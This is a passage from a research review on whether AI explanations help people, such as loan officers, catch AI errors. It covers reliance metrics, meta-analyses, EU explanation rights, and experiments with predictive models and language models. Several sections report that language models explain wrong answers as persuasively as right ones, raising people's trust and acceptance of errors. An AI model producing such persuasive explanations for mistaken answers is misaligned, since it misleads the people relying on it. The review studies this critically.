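People who had used a chat did better even on the answerable questions, where "cannot tell" was wrong, which suggests they hadn't simply learned to give that answer more often. Extra time may also explain the improvement, since people with a chat took about 16 minutes on average and the others about 10. But it can't explain why people using the full Navigator did so much better than people using the chat that only pointed out limits, because both groups took almost equally long. Xuan and colleagues had expected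 this difference because research on misconceptions shows that people revise a false belief more readily when the correction includes a correct alternative.

The online study had no group using an ordinary conversational system, so only the nine interviews provide evidence that such a system fails to correct misreadings. The study also tested participants right after the chat, so it didn't measure lasting effects. A bank that sends applicants attributions could still use the finding by adding, "These figures don't show what you should change."

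### Whether expertise helps

Technical training doesn't reliably prevent people from misreading explanations. Xuan and colleagues cite research that found widespread misuse of interpretability tools among data scientists. An expert in the subject of a decision, though, may recognise that the AI is wrong whatever its explanation.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AI Knows Best?* with 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online. Participants read tutors' comments to students who had just solved a maths problem. They judged whether each comment was effective praise, which is specific and credits effort instead of ability. The language model GPT-4 provided a verdict, and the researchers chose the cases so that it was right 80% of the time. Each person judged 20 cases under each of five conditions. Three of the conditions appear in the table. The other two highlighted parts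 of the text, one with written reasons and one without.

| Condition | Group | Accuracy | Errors where the AI was wrong | Errors where the AI was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | Tutors | 69.6% | 51.6% | 25.1% |
| No AI | Lay people | 71.4% | 53.6% | 22.3% |
| AI verdict only | Tutors | 70.3% | 66.0% | 20.6% |
| AI verdict only | Lay people | 74.2% | 75.5% | 13.4% |
| Verdict with written reasons | Tutors | 72.6% | 75.0% | 15.6% |
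| Verdict with written reasons | Lay people | 74.8% | 79.7% | 11.5% |

The tutors resisted the AI more than the lay people did, whether it was right or wrong. Averaged over all five conditions, the lay people were slightly more accurate because they more often followed an AI that was usually right. At the error rates for the verdict alone, the tutors would have been more accurate if the AI had been right less than about 57% of the time.

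Written reasons made people more likely to follow the AI whether or not it was right. They did not significantly change accuracy, and people took nearly twice as long on each case. Highlighting did not significantly change how often people followed the AI's mistakes.

The study is a weak test of expertise, however, because the tutors were no better at the task without AI than the lay people, who had received the same short training at the start. The tutors were also only 22 years old on average. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier study in which non-experts were less able to judge whether the AI was correct and more likely to rely on it too much. A loan officer who knows from experience which refusals are mistaken might benefit more from his expertise than these tutors did.

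### When aims conflict

An explanation detailed enough for a developer may overwhelm an applicant, and one simple enough for the applicant may not satisfy a regulator. The bank can give them different explanations. Its wish for secrecy is harder to accommodate because, as Martens and colleagues point out, even a single counterfactual can reveal a threshold.

They also list five purposes of explanation, including getting people to accept a system and revealing its faulty reasoning. These two can conflict even in a single explanation given to one person. The bank may hope the applicant accepts the refusal, while she wants to know whether to contest it.

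ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release from November 2026, describes an experiment by University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin. The researchers asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group learned how the AI worked, another learned how it had reached its recommendation in their case, and a third received no explanation. On a seven-point scale, confidence that the process was reliable was 2.82 without an explanation and 4.22 with one. The intention to appeal was 5.26 without an explanation, 4.46 among people who learned how the AI worked, and 4.33 among those who learned how it had reached its recommendation.

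Fewer appeals are good only if people drop the ones they would have lost. The release presents the reduction as good news for courts, but the results don't distinguish between sound rulings and mistaken ones. It is also troubling that a general description of an AI system reduced the intention to appeal almost as much as an account of the recommendation did, because a general description gives a litigant little reason to think that the ruling in her own case was right.

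The researchers found that explanations increased trust mainly by making people feel that the court respected them. People have good reason to value respect, and it may affect whether they see AI rulings as legitimate. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* that people consider AI judges less fair than human ones, and that making the AI's decisions easier to interpret narrows the gap. But a court can treat someone respectfully and still reach the wrong decision. To find out whether explanations help litigants, researchers would have to include some faulty rulings and see whether people appeal them more often than sound ones.

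### What EU law requires

The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. In 2017 Wachter and colleagues argued that the regulation contained no legally binding right to an explanation, but the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), recognised one in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (C-203/22, 2025). The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her credit as insufficient (SCL, *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations*, 2025).

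The Court held that such a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. A complex formula or a description of every step in the calculation isn't enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The bank that showed Lucie all of SmartCredit's weights and arithmetic would not meet this standard. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell a person how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

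According to the Court's press release, *Automatisierte Bonitätsbeurteilung* (2025), the explanation must enable the person to understand the decision and contest it. An explanation that only made the person more willing to accept the decision would not meet this standard. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* reports that the Court also requires a company that considers the information a trade secret to give it to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see.

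Some researchers doubt that current methods can do what the Court wants. According to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), three German researchers argue that the most popular methods cannot, for mathematical reasons, show a person whether the decision about her was wrong. The loan case supports their argument, since a missed payment that the bank recorded by mistake still has an attribution of −3, which does not reveal the mistake.

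Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. It covers decisions that significantly affect people and that an organisation bases on certain high-risk systems. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* confirms that systems for assessing people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. The right applies only where EU law doesn't already provide it. Because the GDPR provision mainly concerns fully automated decisions, Article 86 matters most when a loan officer makes the final decision with the help of a score.

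It is less clear when people can start using Article 86. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but that year the EU postponed many of the rules on high-risk systems. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, the postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and the new date for systems such as credit scoring is 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so its original date appears to stand. However, the rules that define which systems are high-risk were also postponed, so an applicant may not be able to rely on Article 86 before December 2027.

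## Whether explanations of predictive models help people judge outputs

A right to an explanation helps people contest wrong decisions only if explanations help them recognise which decisions are wrong. In most experiments on this, participants act as the loan officer, who sees a system's output and then makes the final decision. The experiments below all use predictive models, which output a label, such as "will repay", or a number, such as a credit score, instead of a written answer.

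### What researchers measure

Opinions are the easiest thing to measure. Researchers ask people to rate, usually on a five-point scale, how satisfied they are with an explanation, how well they understand the AI or how much they trust it. Trust in this sense is an attitude, while reliance is what people do with the AI's output. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, point out that the two can differ. Someone may distrust a system but have to rely on it, or trust one highly just because it agrees with them.

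Four measures describe what people do:

- **Team accuracy:** the share of final decisions that are right when a person decides with the AI's help.
- **Overreliance:** the share of wrong AI outputs that people accept.
- **Underreliance:** the share of right AI outputs that people reject.
- **Error recovery:** the share of cases with a wrong AI output in which the person gives the right answer.

Reliance is appropriate when people accept right outputs and reject wrong ones. With only two possible answers, anyone who rejects a wrong output gets the right answer, so error recovery is 100% minus overreliance. With more answers, error recovery can be lower than that, because people can reject a wrong output and pick another wrong answer.

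These measures count every acceptance as reliance, even if the person would have given the same answer alone. In many recent experiments, people therefore answer first, then see the AI's output and can change their answer. Of the 22 papers that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used this procedure. Researchers can then count how often people switch from a wrong answer to the AI's correct one, and how often they keep a correct answer when the AI's is wrong.

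### How accuracy can rise while judgement gets worse

Suppose a system recommends approving or refusing each loan application, and the bank's loan officers accept or overrule it. Researchers know the right answer in every case. Without explanations, the officers accept 85% of the right recommendations and 60% of the wrong ones. With explanations, they accept 95% of the right ones and 85% of the wrong ones. If the system is right in a share r of cases, and the officers accept a share a of its right recommendations and a share b of its wrong ones, then

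team accuracy = r × a + (1 − r) × (1 − b)

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Error recovery | 40% | 15% |
| Team accuracy if the system is right 80% of the time | 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 76% | 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 79% |
| Team accuracy if the system is right 50% of the time | 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 62.5% | 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 55% |

The officers respond to explanations in the same way in both scenarios, but their accuracy rises in one and falls in the other. Explanations raise accuracy by 10 points on cases where the system is right and lower it by 25 points where it is wrong, so they improve team accuracy when the system is right more than 25/35, or about 71%, of the time.

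In both scenarios, the officers are worse at telling right recommendations from wrong ones when they have explanations. Without explanations, they accept right recommendations 25 percentage points more often than wrong ones, but with explanations the gap is only 10 points. An officer who accepted every recommendation without reading it would be 80% accurate in the first scenario, which is better than either group. A rise in team accuracy therefore doesn't show by itself that people are judging better, so researchers also need to report results separately for right and wrong outputs.

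### Why ratings and prediction tasks mislead

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested whether two common shortcuts for evaluating explanations predict how well people make decisions. One is asking people what they think of the explanations, and the other is forward simulation. They call forward simulation a proxy task because it replaces the decision the explanations are meant to support.

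In one study, participants looked at 24 photographs of meals and judged whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients on the plate. A simulated AI answered 18 of the 24 correctly. It explained its answers either by showing four other meals it considered similar or by listing the main ingredients it had recognised. Both kinds of explanation could reveal a mistake by the AI. For example, an ingredient list might mention bacon and avocado when the photograph showed beets and apples.

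In the first experiment, 183 people saw the true fat content and predicted what the AI would say. In the second, 102 other people judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 65 saw the AI's recommendation with explanations, 19 saw the recommendation alone and 18 had no AI. Everyone who received explanations saw both kinds, one in each half of the session.

| | Similar meals | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
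| Predicting the AI: trust, out of 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Predicting the AI: accuracy | 64% | 64% |
| Own decision: trust, out of 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Own decision: accuracy when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Own decision: accuracy when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

The prediction task did not show that one kind of explanation would help people catch more errors. People who predicted the AI's outputs preferred explanations that showed similar meals, while those who made their own decisions preferred ingredient lists. A developer who asked decision-makers which kind they trusted, and chose on that basis, would have picked the ingredient lists, which left more of the AI's errors uncorrected.

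Buçinca and colleagues think the results differed because people put in different amounts of effort. People who have to predict the AI's output must study its explanation, and participants found the ingredient lists more demanding than the similar meals. People who make their own decision can skip the explanation. The researchers suspect that many skipped the ingredient lists, and that some may have taken the more demanding explanation as a sign of a more competent AI. In a third study, 11 people made the same decisions while thinking aloud, and 8 of them preferred the similar meals, as people had in the prediction task. Thinking aloud may have made them pay more attention.

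Ratings can be much more misleading than this. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment in which people trusted a biased model almost ten times more when given misleading explanations than when given truthful ones that revealed its bias.

In the same study, explanations also raised overall accuracy from 68% to 74%, but only 19 people received recommendations without explanations. The AI alone was right 75% of the time, so participants would have done slightly better by accepting every recommendation.

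### When people and the AI are about equally good

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, observed that in nearly all the studies reporting that explanations improved people's decisions, the AI would have done better alone. In one study, people spotted fake hotel reviews 51% of the time on their own, the AI 87%, and people helped by the AI about 75%. When an AI is more accurate than people, anything that persuades them to follow it will make them more accurate, whether or not it helps them think.

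The researchers therefore asked whether explanations help when people and the AI are about equally good. In that case, people gain little by blindly following the AI, and the best results come when the person and the AI correct each other's mistakes. The researchers call it complementary performance when a team is more accurate than either the person or the AI alone.

The researchers chose three tasks. Two involved deciding whether reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, and the third involved answering multiple-choice logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam. In pilot tests, people were right on 87% of the beer reviews, 85% of the book reviews and 67% of the LSAT questions. The researchers then selected items on which the AI scored 84%, 84% and 65%, respectively.

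The study involved 1,626 people recruited online, with about 100 in each condition. One group worked alone. Another saw the AI's answer and its confidence in that answer, as a percentage. The remaining groups saw the answer and its confidence with one of three kinds of explanation:

- **Top-1** explained only the AI's answer. For a review, it highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI, according to LIME.
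- **Top-2** also explained the second most likely answer, for example by highlighting the negative words in a review that the AI had labelled positive.
- **Adaptive** explained one answer when the AI was confident and two when it was not.

No automated method produced reasonable explanations for the LSAT questions, so one of the researchers wrote a short argument for each answer, including the wrong ones. For the reviews, some people also saw adaptive explanations in which a researcher, rather than LIME, had chosen the phrases.

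Comparing explanations with a display of the AI's confidence was a harder test of explanations than much earlier work had used. Most models can easily produce a confidence figure, so explanations should add something to it. The researchers also paid people to beat the AI. For the reviews, participants earned five cents per correct answer and a bonus for getting more than 90% right, which they couldn't do by copying an AI that was right 84% of the time.

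People helped by the AI did better than either the AI or people working alone on all three tasks, but adding explanations did not increase the benefit. On beer reviews, people were 82% accurate alone, 89% with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw the top-1 explanation. Top-1 explanations did not differ significantly from confidence alone on any task. Explanations chosen by a researcher did not significantly improve on LIME's.

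On beer reviews and LSAT questions, top-1 explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. This resembles the example of the invented loan officers, but here the gains and losses roughly cancelled out in the averages. On book reviews, top-1 explanations improved accuracy by 5% over showing confidence alone when the AI was wrong. Most of the AI's mistakes on those reviews were easy to spot, and the researchers suggest that participants learned to rely on it less after seeing them. About 30% of the book group said they had mostly ignored the AI, compared with 11% of the LSAT group.

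The results for wrong outputs are based on only eight AI mistakes for each set of reviews and seven for the LSAT, because everyone doing a task saw the same material. A different selection of mistakes could have given a different result, as the contrast between beer and book reviews suggests.

The adaptive explanations made people agree with the AI less often when its confidence was low, as their designers intended, but did not make people's final answers more accurate. Doubting an answer doesn't help much if a person can't find a better one. People also can't use low confidence to detect mistakes the AI makes confidently, although only one of the AI's eight mistakes in each set of reviews fell in the more confident half.

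Participants again liked explanations that didn't help them. On beer reviews, 70% of those who saw adaptive explanations chosen by a researcher found the AI's assistance useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence. On the LSAT, the figures were 63% and 45%.

In describing how they had used the AI, 42% of participants with explanations mentioned using them. Only 5% described using them to check the AI's reasoning, while 9% used them to skim the text faster. One participant who checked the reasoning wrote that the AI sometimes focused on the wrong points, which made them more cautious about its advice. Explanations are supposed to help people catch errors this way, but few people seem to use them like that without encouragement.

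### The pooled evidence

Experiments use different tasks, systems and participants, so their results vary. A meta-analysis combines many experiments into one estimate. To put the results on a common scale, it divides the difference between two groups' average scores by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores vary. If people's accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an effect of 0.1 is a difference of one percentage point.

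*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) combined experiments from nine articles. People with an explained AI did better than people with no AI, by 0.59 standard deviations. They did only 0.07 standard deviations better than people who had the AI without explanations, and the 95% confidence interval, from −0.15 to 0.30, is compatible with a small harm or a modest benefit. This second comparison had only 999 observations and left out Bansal and colleagues' experiments. Schemmer and colleagues counted a display of the AI's confidence as an explanation, so those experiments had no group with an unexplained AI.

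Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 studies from 27 articles, three times as many articles. The comparison between an AI with explanations and one without included 7,706 participants. He counted an AI that displayed its confidence as one without explanations. He kept only experiments that assigned different people to each condition, because people who try several conditions may improve through practice. Participants also had to make their own decision, rather than predict the AI's, by choosing between fixed options.

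| Comparison | Effect in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Explained AI against no AI | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Explained AI against unexplained AI, all studies | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| Same, studies with low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| Same, studies with high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |
| Same, feature attributions | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Same, examples | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
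| Same, counterfactuals | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

Most of the benefit of an explained AI therefore comes from its predictions. If accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 points, explanations would raise it by about 0.9 points.

Even that may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, for example by checking whether the researchers had described how they assigned people to groups and whether they had excluded any participants afterwards. The four studies with a high risk reported the largest benefits. When Haag removed them, the overall effect fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant. In the 17 studies with a low risk, it was 0.05, also not significant. Tests found no sign of publication bias, which arises when journals mainly publish favourable results.

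Haag found no reliable difference between types of explanation, although the estimates for them vary. The types may still differ in how well they work, because the intervals for examples and counterfactuals are wide enough to include a moderate benefit or a moderate harm. These results would give little guidance to a bank choosing between a SHAP attribution and a counterfactual for its loan officers.

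Both meta-analyses combine results for overall accuracy, so they can't show whether explanations help people catch errors. In the invented bank, explanations raised accuracy by 3 points when the system was right 80% of the time, even though error recovery fell from 40% to 15%. With a standard deviation of 10 points, that gain would be an effect of 0.3, more than three times Haag's estimate. A small average benefit could therefore come from better judgement or from greater willingness to follow an AI that is usually right, and Bansal and colleagues' results suggest that the second does happen.

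### Different tasks and different people

An average near zero could conceal tasks on which explanations help a lot and others on which they do harm. Schemmer and colleagues calculated that the effect in a new study could plausibly lie anywhere between −0.59 and 0.74. Haag also found moderate variation, but most of it came from five unusual comparisons. Without them, the average effect was 0.10, with little variation. Large benefits and harms are therefore less likely to be common, though the five exceptions may have involved unusual tasks in which explanations matter.

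Haag suspects that an explanation's usefulness depends on how well it fits the task. He describes an experiment by Herm with medical images, in which explanations of why the AI gave its answer took less mental effort and led to better performance than more detailed kinds. In an experiment by Bauer and colleagues, people decided whether to invest in borrowers, with an AI predicting who would repay. LIME attributions changed how people weighed the borrowers' characteristics and sometimes led them to rely on wrong predictions, so that they did worse than people without explanations. Fit could plausibly explain these differences, but Haag did not measure it across the studies he combined.

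Some tasks may also be unsuitable for testing whether explanations help. If a mistake is obvious, people will catch it without an explanation. Bansal and colleagues chose only reviews with a clear right answer, and people alone already got most of them right. In other tasks, an explanation may contain nothing that would let anyone check the output. For example, knowing which rule an AI applied to a defendant doesn't reveal whether he will reoffend in the next two years. Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, had people predict either strangers' incomes or whether defendants would reoffend. The AI's predictions tended to help, but adding the rules behind them brought no further improvement.

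Loan decisions are mostly of this second kind. An attribution of −3 for a missed payment helps a loan officer only if he can compare it with something else, such as a hospital letter in the applicant's file. An experiment that gave him nothing to compare it with would probably find that the attribution didn't help, and that result wouldn't apply to an officer who could look at the file.

Another objection concerns the participants, who were lay people or workers from online platforms in 20 of the 22 papers that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. Such workers may not care much about the outcome, and they lack the background knowledge that might let an expert notice a suspicious explanation. About half of the papers acknowledged this limitation. Seven also used a simulated AI, which may not make the same kinds of mistakes as a real one.

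There is less evidence on professionals, and it is no more encouraging. AIhub describes a study in which fraud analysts worked with explanations from LIME, SHAP and Tree Interpreter, none of which improved their decisions compared with the baseline. The trained tutors who judged praise with GPT-4's help also didn't benefit significantly from its written reasons, though they were no better at the task than lay people. The fraud analysts' result is harder to dismiss because they were experienced and doing their own kind of work. They had to take time away from their jobs to participate, which helps explain why researchers so often use online workers instead.

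### Whether the experiments are well specified

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to the usual definition of appropriate reliance, which counts accepting any wrong output as relying on the AI too much. People have to decide whether to accept an output before they know if it is wrong. If the AI is usually right and nothing about a case suggests otherwise, accepting its output is sensible, even if the output turns out to be wrong.

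The invented loan officers show how the definition can lead to contradictions. The system is right 80% of the time, and the officers with explanations accept 85% of its wrong recommendations, so they seem to rely on it too much. But they are 79% accurate and would reach 80% by accepting every recommendation, which suggests they rely on it too little.

Guo and colleagues avoid this by separating how often people follow the AI from how well they choose when to follow it. Suppose a loan officer and the system disagree about 40 applications, 20 of which include a note giving the reason for a missed payment, such as a hospital stay. The system is right about 18 of the 20 applications without a note, but only 6 of the 20 with one. The officer is right about the rest. He would make 24 right decisions by always following the system and 16 by always following his own judgement. The best policy is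 to follow the system only when there is no note, which gives 18 + 14 = 32 right decisions.

Now suppose the officer follows the system on exactly 20 applications, as the best policy requires, but ignores the notes and picks ten from each group. On average, he makes 9 + 1 + 3 + 7 = 20 right decisions. He relies on the system the right number of times but on the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues measure the two kinds of loss as

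reliance loss = (R − Rₘ) / (R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (Rₘ − B) / (R − R₀)

Here R is the best possible score, 32, and R₀ is the score from always following the better of the two, 24. B is the officer's actual score, 20. Rₘ is the best score possible for someone who follows the system as often as he does, which is also 32. His reliance loss is therefore 0, and his discrimination loss is 12/8 = 1.5. The total is more than 1, which means he does worse than he would by following the system every time.

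When Guo and colleagues applied this method to Bansal and colleagues' LSAT data, they found that participants followed the AI somewhat too often, but that this lowered their scores only slightly. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. Explanations did not significantly reduce either loss. This analysis suggests that making people more sceptical of the AI in general would help very little, though the original study's attention to overreliance might lead a developer to try it, and that people need information that distinguishes the AI's likely mistakes from its likely successes. The best possible score is hard to estimate, because almost every question is different and a calculation from the same data can be too optimistic. Guo and colleagues repeated the analysis with a more conservative method and reached the same conclusions.

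They found a more basic problem with an experiment by Lai and Tan on fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained almost nothing by combining their judgments, so no explanation could have made the team much better than the AI alone. The team's failure to beat the AI is therefore weak evidence about the quality of the explanations.

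To avoid such problems, researchers would have to fully specify the decision before testing. In Guo and colleagues' framework, this means stating what the right answer depends on, how the cases arise, what information people have, what they can choose and how each choice is scored. For example, if an experiment doesn't tell loan officers how often the system is right, they may accept the system's mistakes because they overestimate its accuracy or because they misread particular applications. Telling them the accuracy might fix the first problem but not necessarily the second. If researchers can't tell why the officers accepted the mistakes, they can't learn from the experiment what a better explanation should contain.

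The framework also implies a limit on what explanations can achieve. An explanation calculated from an application and the system's output gives an ideal decision-maker no new information if she already has both and knows how often the system is right in every kind of case. It can help only people who lack some of that knowledge or can't make full use of it, which includes every real loan officer. Researchers should therefore be able to say what an explanation is supposed to help a loan officer work out. *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* criticizes researchers for instead testing explanations against a wide range of criteria unrelated to any particular task.

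These criticisms weaken the evidence against explanations, since a badly designed experiment can miss a real benefit, but they weaken the evidence in favour at least as much. Many of the favourable results come from experiments in which people could improve their accuracy just by following an AI that was more accurate than they were, and the studies with the highest risk of bias reported the largest gains.

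The experiments also test only whether a local explanation improves the accuracy of single decisions, not whether explanations help people decide if a model is fit for use. Bansal and colleagues cite a hospital model whose global explanation showed that it treated a history of asthma as lowering a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. Medical experts suspected that this pattern was spurious. A doctor who saw only the model's prediction for one patient might never have noticed it.

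## Whether language models' explanations help people judge answers

Unlike predictive models, language models write their own explanations, usually without being asked. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* that these models rarely give an answer alone. The researchers suspect this is because the models are trained on people's preferences, and people tend to prefer longer responses.

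A written explanation can contain more than an attribution can, including facts the reader didn't know. Suppose a loan officer asks a language model to review an applicant's file, and it recommends refusal because she has been in her job for less than a year. The officer can see from the file that she has been there for two years and discount the recommendation. If the model had written that her employment history "suggests a risk of default", he would have had no specific claim to check.

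The drawback of using a model's explanation to judge its answer is that both come from the same model, and the explanation usually supports the answer. A model that has misread a file may repeat the misreading in its explanation, and it can explain a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. To prepare their experiment, Kim and colleagues asked ChatGPT why various wrong answers were correct. Its explanations were much like those it gave when they simply asked it the questions.

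Most of these explanations may not accurately describe how the model reached its answer, but they could still help a reader judge whether the answer is right. The experiments below test only whether they help readers do this.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Kim and colleagues gave 308 people eight factual questions with two possible answers each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. They picked questions that most people in a pilot test had got wrong, so that participants would have a reason to use the AI. Each participant received four right answers and four wrong ones from a fictional language model called Theta. An answer came by itself, with a one-paragraph explanation, with three links to sources, or with both. In the table, overall accuracy is the average of people's accuracy when Theta was right and when it was wrong.

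| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Without explanations or sources, people agreed with Theta more often when it was wrong, presumably because the wrong answers to these questions were more intuitive. Explanations increased agreement by 11 points when Theta was right and by about 5 when it was wrong. People rated how well the explanations justified the answers almost the same when the answer was right (an average of 5.52 out of 7) as when it was wrong (5.51). Explanations also made people more confident in their final answers, whether Theta was right or wrong.

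Sources increased people's agreement with Theta's right answers and raised error recovery from 21.8% to 31.8%. When people also had an explanation, error recovery was only 23.1%, though the study found no significant interaction between explanations and sources in how often people agreed with Theta.

People opened a link in only about a quarter of the cases where they had one. Some treated links as a sign of quality, and 29 participants wrote that they had rejected answers without any. This worked in the study because the researchers had checked that the links were real and relevant, but it could mislead people whose chatbot cites irrelevant or nonexistent sources. Another 45 participants wrote that they had rejected answers because they conflicted with the sources, which is a better reason.

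The researchers also noticed that 3 of their 12 explanations of wrong answers contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil began with "yes" and then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts Brazil's share at about half. People followed wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent or when there was no explanation. Anyone can spot such a contradiction without knowing the subject, but the other nine explanations of wrong answers contained none. The researchers also had not planted the contradictions, so those three questions may have differed from the rest in other ways.

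### Reasoning traces and arguments on both sides

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested reasoning traces, which Kim and colleagues did not. The study used maths, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. The participants were high-school graduates, who would know enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each judged whether eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1 were correct. Half the answers were wrong, and participants lost 25 cents of a bonus for each mistaken judgement.

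The study had five groups of 25 people. The first saw only the answers, and the second saw them with R1's full reasoning trace. The third saw a summary of the trace, which is closer to what most commercial chatbots show. The fourth read a one-sided rationale, in which a second model argued that the answer was correct. The fifth read a two-sided rationale, in which that model argued both for and against the answer.

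| Group | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference (points) | "False trust" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 41.9% |
| Summary of trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 43.6% |
| One-sided rationale | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 43.9% |
| Two-sided rationale | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. If people accept a share a of right answers and a share b of wrong ones, and half of all answers are wrong, then

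false trust = b / (a + b)

For the answer-only group, false trust is 54.2 / (60.4 + 54.2) = 47.3%. False trust can therefore fall even when people accept just as many wrong answers, as long as they accept more right ones. This is why the trace group had lower false trust than the answer-only group, although both accepted about 54% of the wrong answers.

These figures suggest that every kind of explanation helped somewhat, which doesn't match the paper's summary of its results. According to the introduction, traces and rationales significantly increased false trust compared with showing the answer alone, but the answer-only group had the highest false trust of all. According to a footnote, this group may have lacked the knowledge to tell right answers from wrong ones. But the researchers assigned people to groups at random, so the other groups should have known just as little.

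Palod and colleagues also conclude that only two-sided rationales helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. But people shown traces did equally well by the difference in the table, and both groups judged 60.4% of answers correctly. People shown two-sided rationales did, however, accept wrong answers least often, which matters if accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one.

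Even that advantage could be due to chance. The results section contains no significance tests, and each acceptance rate comes from about 100 judgements. If the judgements are independent, the 7.3-point gap between the two-sided and answer-only groups on wrong answers has a standard error of about 7 points, so chance would often produce a gap this large. The evidence for an effect of traces on right answers is stronger, because that effect is 14.6 points, more than twice its standard error. Even so, with this many comparisons, it would not be very surprising for chance to produce one or two effects of that size.

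The two-sided rationales were also less informative than they sound. R1 had solved one integral correctly, and the case against its answer listed mistakes someone might make, such as forgetting a factor of one half, without identifying any in the solution. A reader who can't do the integral can't tell whether such a warning applies.

After each problem, participants who had seen an explanation rated whether it helped them understand how the model reached its answer. One-sided rationales were rated helpful most often, 83.0% of the time, although a different model had written them afterwards. Traces were rated helpful least often, 56.5% of the time. When people found a trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they didn't, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly, since most of the answers that came with unhelpful traces were wrong. A confusing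 trace may therefore be a useful warning, which readers would lose if a developer replaced it with a tidy summary.

### Visual puzzles and logic questions

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), explanations did not help participants on one task but helped them a great deal on another. The researchers recruited university students in technical subjects and paid them for each correct answer.

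The first task used visual puzzles in which people choose which of eight options completes a grid of shapes with one panel missing. In one study, 27 students answered each puzzle on their own, again after seeing the AI's answer, and a third time after seeing either a written explanation or a heatmap. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the answer, then stayed about the same, at 48.8%, after the explanation. Their confidence barely changed after they saw the answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5 after the explanation.

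In a second study, Cohen and colleagues divided 100 other students into five groups of 20. One group worked alone and got 24.6% of the puzzles right. The other four saw the AI's answers, which were right on 6 of the 10 puzzles. One of these groups saw only the answers, and the other three also saw either a written explanation, a heatmap or the AI's probability for each option. The four groups scored between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no significant differences between them.

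Error recovery was 16.2% with written explanations and 37.5% with probabilities. The difference rests on few cases (13 of 80 against 30 of 80), and the test across the four groups narrowly missed significance (p = .055). The answers with written explanations also came from a language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while those with probabilities came from a network built for such puzzles. The network's mistakes may have been easier to notice, which could also explain the difference.

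In the third study, 80 students answered ten LSAT logic questions, again in groups of 20. ChatGPT-5 had answered six of the ten correctly. One group read ChatGPT-5's explanations, and another read a human expert's explanations from an earlier experiment by Bansal and colleagues.

| What came with the AI's answer | Accepted right answers | Error recovery | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
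| The model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| An expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

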